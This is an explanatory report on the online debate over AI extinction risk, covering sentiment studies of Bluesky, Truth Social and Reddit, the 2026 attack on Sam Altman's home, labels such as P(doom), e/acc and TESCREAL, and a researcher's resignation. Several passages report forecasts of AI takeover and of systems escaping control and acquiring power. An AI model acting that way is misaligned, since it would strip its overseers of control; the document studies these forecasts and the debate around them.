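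The other participant compared Bluesky with Truth Social, the platform of Donald Trump's media company, as stand-ins for the American left and right. Keyword searches found about 500,000 posts on Bluesky and 70,000 on Truth Social. From 10,000 posts on each platform, GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims, which the analyst then grouped by topic. For the 30 topics with substantial discussion on both platforms, the model listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, some of them duplicates.

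Bluesky was much more negative about AI. The analyst searched by hand and struggled to find any post there that clearly treated AI as a force for good. The exact figures are unreliable, however. The published text described 64% of Bluesky claims as "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social, but a reader pointed out that the chart seemed to give both numbers for Bluesky, with 64% somewhat negative and 15% very negative. The other participant agreed that this was worth raising, called the work exploratory, and was confident only that positive posts were scarce on Bluesky.

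GPT-5 also misread jokes and sarcasm, and sometimes cited a post as evidence for the opposite of what the poster meant. If people on one platform are ironic more often than people on another, the model will misread them more often, and its mistakes can look like a difference of opinion between the two communities. Without an error rate for each platform, nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from these mistakes. A claim about what people on Bluesky believe therefore needs more checking than a claim about what someone argues in an essay.

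### How hostile are Reddit's AI communities?

Tone is easier to compare on Reddit, where all the boards run on the same software. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts made on 25 boards between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. They called 21 boards polarized because they exist to support, oppose or fight about AI. The other four, such as r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, are for general discussion of AI.

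The researchers removed deleted posts, duplicates and posts with almost no text, which left 64,776 posts from the polarized boards and 270,871 from the general ones. The percentages below are based on these posts. The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way "likely to make you leave a discussion". Harsh criticism of an AI company counted only if it was insulting. They also recorded the main target of each toxic post.

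Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand and found 112 of them toxic. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models on the same posts and chose GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed best with the human labels. It found 79% of the toxic posts, and 73% of the posts it labelled toxic were toxic according to the researchers. Missed posts and false alarms partly cancel out, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than the label on any one post.

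| Boards | Cleaned posts | Toxic | Whom or what the toxic posts attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | 67.2% attack people who oppose AI |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | 46.5% attack people who support AI |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | About 40% attack each side |
| All polarized boards | 64,776 | 30.0% | Mostly people |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | 67.5% attack AI systems and companies |

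When each board counted as a single observation, civility did not differ significantly among pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed boards, so the data did not show that people who defend AI were more civil than people who attack it. The larger, statistically significant difference was between polarized boards, which were set up to argue about AI, and general boards, which were set up for other purposes.

The pattern over time suggests that the communities' own habits matter. In March 2025, OpenAI's new image generator produced a flood of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and posting on the polarized boards rose by 141%. The share of toxic posts stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April. Either newcomers adopted the existing tone or the boards attracted people who already shared it, and the data cannot show which. Differences in moderation could also explain part of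 the gap between the polarized and general boards. The study excludes deleted posts, so if moderators of the general boards delete more insults, those boards will look calmer than their members are. It also excludes comments, where much of the arguing on Reddit happens.

For the debate about extinction, the 30% figure is easy to misuse. Most of the polarized boards are about AI art and other AI-generated content, as names such as r/DefendingAIArt, r/ArtistHate and r/aislop suggest. The largest, r/antiai, opposes AI in general. Among the 21, r/AIDangers sounds closest to catastrophic risk, but it supplied only 1,467 of the cleaned posts, or just over 2%. The sample does not include r/ControlProblem at all, while r/singularity, where people do discuss superintelligence, is one of the general boards with the low combined rate. An illustrator who thinks a program has stolen her work has a different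 grievance from someone who fears for the species. People who argue about extinction may be just as rude, but this study can't tell us. (Whether rudeness changes the minds of people who read it is a separate question.)

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Most communities can tolerate some rudeness, but talk of violence is more serious. After a crime in April 2026, people looked closely at how groups that warn of extinction deal with such talk.

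Before dawn on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to the gate. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to court records cited in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO*, he had tried to break in and said he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He faces federal charges and a state charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026), and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police had also been trying to identify a woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For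 Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

Several independent sources indicate that the suspect feared extinction. Prosecutors say he carried a document about "our impending extinction" in which he named AI executives and wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that on Discord, a group chat service, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and described AI development as "a race to the grave". Before the attack, he also told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race.

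It is much less clear what turned this fear into an alleged attack. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported in April that nobody knew which events or content had prompted it. If the court accepts the claim of psychosis, that would complicate any explanation based on what he read but not rule it out, since a psychotic person's fear can focus on a frightening idea.

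### How campaign groups police talk of violence

Some of the suspect's messages were on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no role in the organization. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. After the attack they banned him and began deleting his messages, then stopped because investigators might need them. This is the account of PauseAI, which had an interest in appearing distant from him. FOX LA reported that he had been active two years earlier, but a CNN report carried by KRDO said that he had posted in the weeks before the attack.

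One message, dated 3 December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It is chilling to read after a firebombing, but in an ordinary week it could have come from someone organizing a petition. If moderators banned everyone who said it was time to act, they would ban much of any protest movement.

The suspect had also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says that someone told him yes, and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant that the people there heard nothing more from him. Any such rule has this drawback, but allowing the talk would have been worse, since others might have joined in.

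PauseAI and Stop AI have different rules about breaking the law. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Stop AI's founders belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organization, expelled them for wanting illegal civil disobedience. Elmore also vets volunteers and closely controls the organization's messages. Stop AI later staged protests at OpenAI while insisting on nonviolence.

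Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, had already been accused of breaking that commitment. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had earlier allegedly assaulted another member. Stop AI said in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that he had attacked someone who refused him access to money and had "betrayed our core values". He was still missing in April 2026. The group's rule against violence let it reject him quickly but didn't prevent the alleged assault.

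### Does apocalyptic language make violence more likely?

Altman responded to the attack by writing that fear about AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had escalated the rhetoric in the first place. AI executives, including Altman, have been warning about catastrophe for years.

The case against apocalyptic language is that people who think the end is near will accept more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, supports this with examples from other movements. The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, justified nearly twenty years of bombings as a way to avert the disaster he thought technology would bring. The Islamic State used prophecies of the last days to create urgency and excuse brutality. Abrams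 also cites the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths, whose leader came out of the rationalist community and turned to violence partly over AI, but notes that the leader does not represent that community.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the AI safety movement, applies the argument to campaigners. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. She names Yudkowsky in particular and asks how long the people "fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility.

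Abrams chose cases in which violence occurred, so examples like these show that apocalyptic belief and violence can go together, but not how often they do. A poll that Abrams cites found that nearly 40% of Americans, around a hundred million people, believed in 2022 that they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them attack anyone, so believing in a coming apocalypse is a very poor predictor of violence. The belief could still matter when warnings reach tens of millions of people, since one additional attacker is enough to kill someone. People also have grievances about AI other than extinction. Shortly before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers".

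People who give these warnings reply that a sincere warning is not incitement. Incitement means urging others to commit a crime, and American law generally requires that the speaker intend to cause imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed. Saying that a company's product may kill everyone is a claim about the product. A doctor who says a factory is poisoning a town has not told anyone to burn the factory down, even if a listener does. PauseAI similarly calls it opportunistic to use one man's alleged crime to discredit a peaceful movement. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in Goldman's article against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force.

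This answers the accusation that campaigners incited the attack, but it doesn't settle whether their language raises the danger of violence. A statement can be sincere, lawful and even true, and still push an unstable person towards violence. Whether it is worth making then depends largely on how real the risk is. Toned-down warnings could leave the public and governments unprepared if extinction is a serious possibility, but if it is a fantasy, the fear does harm with little benefit. Abrams asks for a discussion based on "facts and not fear", but that doesn't help people who are afraid after looking at the facts.

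Campaigners can be open about their beliefs and still criticize companies without calling individual employees murderers. They can also give frightened people something lawful to do. PauseAI argues that without organized movements such people would be left alone with their despair, and Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". That seems sensible, but the Altman case cannot confirm it, because the suspect had access to both groups and, as far as anyone has reported, did not take part in either one's campaigns.

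Communities can also refuse to treat violence as an option to weigh. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 64% of respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die, and that only results count, could conclude that an attack was justified. One answer is that an attack would fail by the same standard, because other companies would carry on and the public would turn against the campaign. But that answer leaves room for someone to look for a case in which violence would work. The public responses mostly avoided relying on it. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "utterly indefensible". The newsletter writer thezvi stated a rule without exceptions in the title *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. PauseAI's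 *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* does say that violence is contrary to the group's objectives, but adds that, "more to the point", it is morally wrong.

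## Where did the labels come from, and what do they do to the debate?

Much of the online argument about AI and extinction uses short labels that someone coined in a post or comment. A label can compress a long argument, as P(doom) does, or help a movement recruit members, as "e/acc" did when people added it to their profiles. It can also discredit an opponent ("doomer industrial complex") or group together people who disagree with one another (TESCREAL). Most of these labels do more than one of these things, whether or not their users intend it.

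### P(doom): one number, many questions

The programmer Tim Tyler is the first person known to have written "p(doom)". In a LessWrong comment on 25 May 2009, he asked why people had overestimated it so consistently and suggested that some of them wanted attention. One of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100 in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler was referring to the end of the world in general and did not mention AI.

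Members of LessWrong already liked to state their beliefs as probabilities, so the shorthand p(doom) suited them, and AI researchers picked it up too. The term reached the general press in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when Hinton, Bengio and other well-known researchers began warning of catastrophe. That July, *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (Eisikovits, 2023) explained it to Fortune's readers as the name for predictions that executives and safety researchers had been making for months. The next year, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

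Stating a number should make disagreements easier to see, but only if everyone's number answers the same question. These four don't:

| Who | Figure | Probability of what |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman, podcaster | 10% | AI killing everyone at any time in the future (apparently) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years of 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
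| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | Doom, if someone builds superintelligence |

Fridman and Hubinger give nearly the same number, but Hubinger's is far more alarming because a 10% risk per decade, sustained for a century, would add up to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The "apparently" comes from a LessWrong post, *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024). King, who had argued about the subject at length on Twitter, was inferring what Fridman meant.

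Christiano and Irving also seem to agree. But Irving's figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence. To get an overall probability, he would have to multiply it by the chance of that happening, so if he put that chance at 40%, his overall figure would be 20%, leaving aside any other route to doom. Christiano's figure starts from powerful AI too, but covers outcomes that many people would not call doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out how he reached it in 2023:

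- 22% for an AI takeover
- another 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war
- another 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as "driving ourselves crazy" or creating a permanent dystopia

These add up to 46%. Christiano thought most people would die in only half of the takeovers, which is an 11% chance. Adding the 9% gives a 20% chance that most people die within ten years. In more than half of the outcomes that make up his 46%, most people are still alive after ten years. The Independent nonetheless reported his view in a May 2023 headline as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". Christiano had warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

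People can also give very different P(doom) figures while nearly agreeing about the chance of extinction by the middle of the century. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a P(doom) of about 12% on Shapira's podcast and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. A LessWrong commenter who thought Buterin overconfident gave a P(doom) of 60% but a 10% chance of extinction by 2050.

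The confusion can also lead people to misunderstand each other's views about what should be done. One of King's readers imagined a conversation in which Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take control of the future but leave people alive. Alice counts this as doom and puts the probability of doom at 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects people to stay in charge, when he expects them to lose control and thinks building AI is worth it anyway.

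More precise terms than P(doom) are available. *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes between "gigadeath" (billions of people die), human extinction, and an existential disaster, in which the future loses much or all of its potential value. An existential disaster could happen without anyone dying. But these terms are longer, and P(doom) caught on because it is short.

King also thinks the term is bad rhetoric. Campaigners persuaded the public to worry about climate change and nuclear war without asking anyone to accept a personal probability, and supporters of e/acc often reply that a P(doom) is a made-up number. This reply has some merit. One commenter under the post argued that if such guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, almost any P(doom) was compatible with almost any risk. Another corrected the arithmetic by applying the factor to the odds. An estimate of 10%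 would then mean a range from about 1% to about 50%, which is only slightly informative.

"I'm worried about AI risk" is as vague as a P(doom), as defenders of the term point out, but people don't mistake it for a measurement. Another objection on LessWrong is that a forecast can hide the forecaster's own power over the result. This applies particularly to Altman, Amodei and Musk, because the head of an AI company who gives a P(doom) as if the outcome were outside his control is talking partly about his own future decisions.

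Guests at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area also asked one another for their P(doom) as small talk, and King recalls a joke on Twitter that anyone whose number was too low would be denied access to the "EA cuddle pile". If a high number helps people fit in, some will overstate theirs, which makes the figures worse evidence of what people believe.

### e/acc and decel

The name "effective accelerationism" combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", a school of thought. Its best-known figure, the British philosopher Nick Land, regards ever faster capitalism and technology as the way to transform society. The earliest known reference to effective accelerationism is a May 2022 newsletter by four people who used only their Twitter names, including @BasedBeffJezos, a play on Jeff Bezos's name.

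The short form, "e/acc", fits in a profile, which made it good for recruiting. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added it to theirs during 2023. Anyone could do the same without joining an organization or reading the newsletter, and strangers who shared the outlook could then recognize one another in any thread. People could leave just as easily, as Narayanan did.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The magazine had the media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of Jezos and Verdon, and said that naming him was in the public interest. Later that month Verdon spoke to Fridman under his own name, as the creator of the movement.

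The movement defends its vocabulary by arguing that caution also harms people. If AI can cure diseases and reduce poverty, a year's delay means that people die whom it would have saved. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. On this view, "decel" is a fair description because it draws attention to a choice that people otherwise treat as harmless. Supporters also see themselves as a counterweight to a cautious consensus and think that many competing AI systems in an open market would be safer than central control by governments.

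Verdon also argues from physics that the universe tends towards greater entropy (roughly, disorder), that living things speed this up by using energy, and that civilization should therefore grow and use as much energy as it can. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a tendency in nature is no reason for people to help it along. The argument about delay is much better, but it assumes that people will survive to enjoy the benefits, which is the point in dispute.

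The other side's vocabulary isn't neutral either. Bristow and colleagues point out that using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem for the people it affects. People who call their own concerns "long term" make themselves sound farsighted, and the term may be wrong, since an AI system could escape control within a decade. "Ethics" is also misleading as the name of one side, because effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy.

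"Decel" fits someone who wants a pause in AI development reasonably well, but e/acc supporters also use it for the degrowth movement, which wants rich countries to produce and consume less for environmental and social reasons. Many people who fear superintelligence would welcome faster progress in medicine or clean energy, so calling them decels implies a position they don't hold. In November 2023, Buterin tried to include them with "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for "defensive". It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better defences against pandemics, rather than speeding up all technologies.

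"e/acc" also covers a wide range of opinion. After Trump won the 2024 election, when investors were hoping for lighter regulation, the technology entrepreneur Mark Pincus used the movement's name in commenting on the result. Verdon has suggested that natural selection could lead AI to replace humans as the dominant species. An investor who wants faster permits for data centres may not expect to share a label with him.

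### Who is a doomer?

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s it referred to members of online groups about oil depletion who expected industrial society to collapse. In 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon character, a young man who has given up on the future. The word therefore already suggested a mood rather than an argument when people began applying it to those who feared AI.

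The label "doomer" was in heavy use by November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days. Fortune (2023) quoted a post that told "Doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt". Beff Jezos replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." Nobody, he wrote, would trust "EAs and Doomers ever again". The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it and had said nothing about extinction, so calling its members doomers gave them a motive they had not stated.

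Journalists then linked the word "doomer" to p(doom). Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) said that "A high p(doom) means you're a doomer", someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and recklessly. This definition combines a forecast with an opinion about what companies should do, although plenty of people hold one without the other. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly as high as 25% and still runs an AI company. Someone else could put the chance of extinction at 1% and think that high enough to justify a halt.

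In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will do humanity more harm than good. That definition would include people who worry only about jobs or surveillance. Two articles can't show how most people use the word "doomer", but the wider meaning is useful to anyone who wants to dismiss ordinary complaints about AI along with the fear of extinction.

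Some people call themselves doomers. Shapira titled his episode with Buterin "VITALIK vs. AI DOOMER", with himself as the doomer, and Bay Area hosts have held gatherings for doomers and the curious. Adopting an insult can weaken it. King, who also wants AI development slowed, objects to the word because it lumps many people together, so that one person's bad argument becomes an excuse to ignore them all. He thinks people who reject the label may still listen to a warning in ordinary language.

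One commenter disagreed with King, arguing that changing the vocabulary would not help much because believing that AI may well kill everyone is odd enough to mark someone as an outsider, whatever words they use. King replied that people respond more to familiar phrases than to the ideas behind them, but neither of them offered data.

A post by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, illustrates King's complaint about treating doomers as one group. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that five large American companies were competing closely, so a single AI model was unlikely to dominate everything. This is a reasonable argument against one scenario, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who expect several AI systems to slip out of control together, or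 who think that competition makes companies careless. Sacks added that the race could change.

### The "doomer industrial complex"

By November 2025, Sacks was using a longer expression, "Doomer Industrial Complex". The headline of *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) sums up his claim as a billion-dollar plot by this complex to brainwash the public. The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", in which arms makers and the armed forces shared an interest in military spending. Critics of the AI safety movement were already using a similar expression, "AI existential risk industrial complex".

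"Doomer" makes a person sound gloomy, while "industrial complex" makes them sound paid. The second label encourages readers to ask who is behind a warning before they ask whether it is true. That is fair to ask of any campaign, and some people who talk about AI risk online do receive funding. But funding alone doesn't make an argument wrong, and the same suspicion would apply to Sacks, who made his career as a technology investor.

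The phrase also implies that the public dislikes AI because of campaigns, not because of AI itself. People who have lost work to a chatbot or who object to a data centre near their home did not need a campaign to make them dislike AI. A campaign could still have made them angrier or better organized, so the claim is not absurd. To support it, Sacks would need to show that opinion changed in the places the campaigns reached, and that it changed after they arrived.

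### TESCREAL and guilt by association

Critics on the left have a bundling word of their own. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on discrimination by AI systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 in a draft paper. Torres introduced it to a wider audience that June in an essay for the website Truthdig, and the journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024. The letters stand for seven ideologies:

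- transhumanism, which wants to improve human bodies and minds through technology
- extropianism, an early and strongly libertarian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to a superintelligence that transforms the world
- cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that intelligence will spread through the universe
- rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
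- longtermism, which holds that people in the far future count as much as people alive today

Gebru and Torres argue first from history. The seven groups overlap in membership, share founders and, in their account, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They then argue from a shared goal. In all seven they find the hope of a technological utopia, with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the way to reach it. If the alternative is either utopia or extinction, almost any project can seem justified, including building a system with no defined purpose, which they consider unsafe in itself. The quarrel between accelerationists and doomers is on this view a family dispute between people who agree that AGI will decide humanity's fate. (Gebru and Torres also say that the dispute distracts from harm that AI is doing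 now.)

The overlap is real. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did much to develop the extinction argument, have both described themselves as transhumanists. The theory would also explain why so many people who warn about superintelligence have ended up building AI, which otherwise looks strange. Someone who believes that AGI is coming anyway and could produce a paradise has a motive to build it first.

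Critics reply that TESCREAL implies guilt by association. Writing in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accuses Gebru and Torres of treating different philosophies as one movement and taking thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, co-wrote a piece that calls TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory because some of the seven philosophies it groups together contradict one another.

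The objection is stronger because Gebru and Torres call someone a "TESCREAList" if the person appears to them to endorse any of the seven ideologies. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to buy mosquito nets because effective altruists recommend it could therefore count, even if she has never thought about AGI. The label would then connect her to eugenics through people whose work she has never read.

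Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the historical claim from the accusation by using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the conceptions of it that people hold. AI safety is a concept that almost anyone can accept. Someone who wants safe AI so that humanity can colonize the galaxy holds one conception of it, and critics can reject that conception without rejecting the concept. Bristow and colleagues add that Gebru and Torres themselves acknowledge uncertainty about how far AI developers believe in the TESCREAL ideas.

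The theory seems best used as history, which can help explain who funds an idea and whose hopes have influenced it. The claim that a superintelligent machine might be uncontrollable doesn't become false because transhumanists made it first. The label also describes the present debate poorly. It groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, with Andreessen, who compares stopping it to murder, so Gebru and Torres need the words "doomer" and "accelerationist" to distinguish them.

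### Do the labels add up to two camps?

The labels divide people in different places, which suggests that the debate has more than two camps. An e/acc supporter who sees only accelerationists and decels would put Yudkowsky and Gebru on the same side, since both object to the race for AGI. The TESCREAL label groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen and excludes Gebru. The division between AI ethics and AI safety separates Gebru from Yudkowsky but leaves out Andreessen.

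Bristow and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They describe the stereotypes of ethics and safety, then list people who fit neither, including e/acc and d/acc supporters, security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people outside the rich countries. Political affiliation doesn't sort people neatly either, since people on both the left and the right disagree about whether uncontrollable AI is a risk. When they wrote, in September 2024, they knew of no comprehensive map of these opinions. The later map, which divides about 740 accounts on X into five groups, is one attempt, but it covers only that network.

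The two-camp picture is partly right. Bristow and colleagues themselves note that people's opinions about how urgent the problem is, where money should go and whether the other side is sincere often depend on how likely they think AI is to become uncontrollable. The two camps may therefore summarize people's views on that one issue fairly well but be a poor guide to what they want governments to do.

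In their paper, they argue from published writing and don't count how many people hold each combination of views. They withheld some of the references to protect individuals and keep attention off particular quarrels, and they ask readers who need those references to get in touch. This is considerate, but it makes parts of their case hard to check. Their belief that only a minority reject building bridges between the two sides is also hard to check.

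### Do labels change what readers think?

Labels might create the camps they are meant to describe, a concern Bristow and colleagues take from research on political conflict. When people sort themselves into groups whose members agree on everything, the other side becomes easier to stereotype, and there are fewer "surprising validators", people who confirm a point that their own side usually denies. A safety researcher who publicly criticizes colleagues for dismissing discrimination is one example. Someone who fears being called a doomer or a TESCREAList for agreeing with the wrong people may keep quiet.

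This is plausible, but the works that argue against these labels contain no experiments on readers. Bristow and colleagues rely on conceptual argument and studies of other conflicts, and King introduces his post as "Complete speculation". The ranking experiments by Piccardi, Gauthier and their colleagues didn't test labels either. They changed which posts people saw, and they dealt with party politics.

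Researchers could easily test the effect of these labels. They could show people the same short argument about extinction, attributed at random to "an AI doomer", "an AI safety researcher" or "a computer scientist", then ask how convincing it was, whether the writer was worth listening to, and what else the writer probably believed. If readers credited the "doomer" with opinions that appeared nowhere in the text, that would suggest the label leads people to merge different views, as its critics suspect. The results could depend heavily on the sample, because people who have never heard the word might react quite differently from regular users of X.

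### "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI

On 29 September 2026, hours after a White House lunch with technology executives, President Trump signed an order that gave the US government a new name for AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that some of the executives signed a separate accord. Under the order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. The order also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old name.

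According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so only the name changed. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, it covers the software that ranks posts on X.

Trump said he objected to the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations "makes intelligence fake". Hindustan Times gives another motive, the hope of improving an unpopular technology's reputation. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls the new name "just marketing" that suits AI developers. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital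 ethics at the University of Melbourne, doubts the name will stick and says it exaggerates what current systems can do.

For the debate about extinction, the bigger problem is that "superintelligence" already had a different meaning. Most warnings concern superintelligence in the older sense, which nobody has built yet. MIRI wants people to stop trying to build it but doesn't want to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters. Under the government's new definition, MIRI's demand sounds like a call to ban all AI, and an official who says that Super Intelligence is already helping doctors seems to be saying that the AI in the warnings already exists and is harmless. The government may not have meant the order to confuse anyone, but campaigners will now have to explain which superintelligence they mean.

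The meaning could change again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. Under the order, he is to say whether the new term should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. A definition limited to the most capable systems would bring the official meaning closer to the campaigners'.

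## How can a single post or account set the agenda?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with almost no online following, got senators, television presenters and the heads of AI companies talking about human extinction for days with seven posts on X. He had no authority over any of them, unlike President Trump, who three weeks later ordered government agencies to use particular words in his order on "Super Intelligence". Media researchers call what Coxon did agenda-setting, which means influencing what people think about. Changing people's opinions or getting a law passed is harder.

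### What Coxon claimed

Coxon began the thread on the evening of 8 September 2026 by announcing that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He also warned that AI systems would soon be superhuman and able to "acquire real power and resources", according to NDTV, which quotes most of the thread.

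The third post contains his best-known sentence, that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives play this down in the press but admit to fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but wanted to build the technology first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. In the remaining posts he called this a gamble that no private company should launch from its internal chat, and urged researchers in the labs to consider demanding different conditions. He also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

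Most of this is testimony about what people at two companies believe, which Coxon was well placed to give. His account of their beliefs could be accurate even if they are wrong about AI. He did not claim to have uncovered misconduct. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, not fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that the pressure would lead it to do so. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

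Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to AI safety campaigners, criticizes journalists for treating a forecast as a disclosure. That criticism is reasonable for the thread alone, but a senior Anthropic employee made a disclosure of his own less than an hour and a half later.

### Agreement from inside Anthropic

That evening Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence pursue human goals and was "not clearly on track" to find one. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's post had 37.2 million views by 10 September, according to the copy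 that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

In a follow-up, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anyone who saw only his first post would have missed this clarification.

Hubinger and Coxon also gave different deadlines. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Some writers confused the two almost immediately. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, quotes Hubinger correctly but summarizes his figure as a 10% risk "this decade". Fitting the same 10% into the roughly four years before 2031 would more than double the risk in each year. *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası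 yankı uyandırdı*, by the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber, gives Coxon's deadline as ten years.

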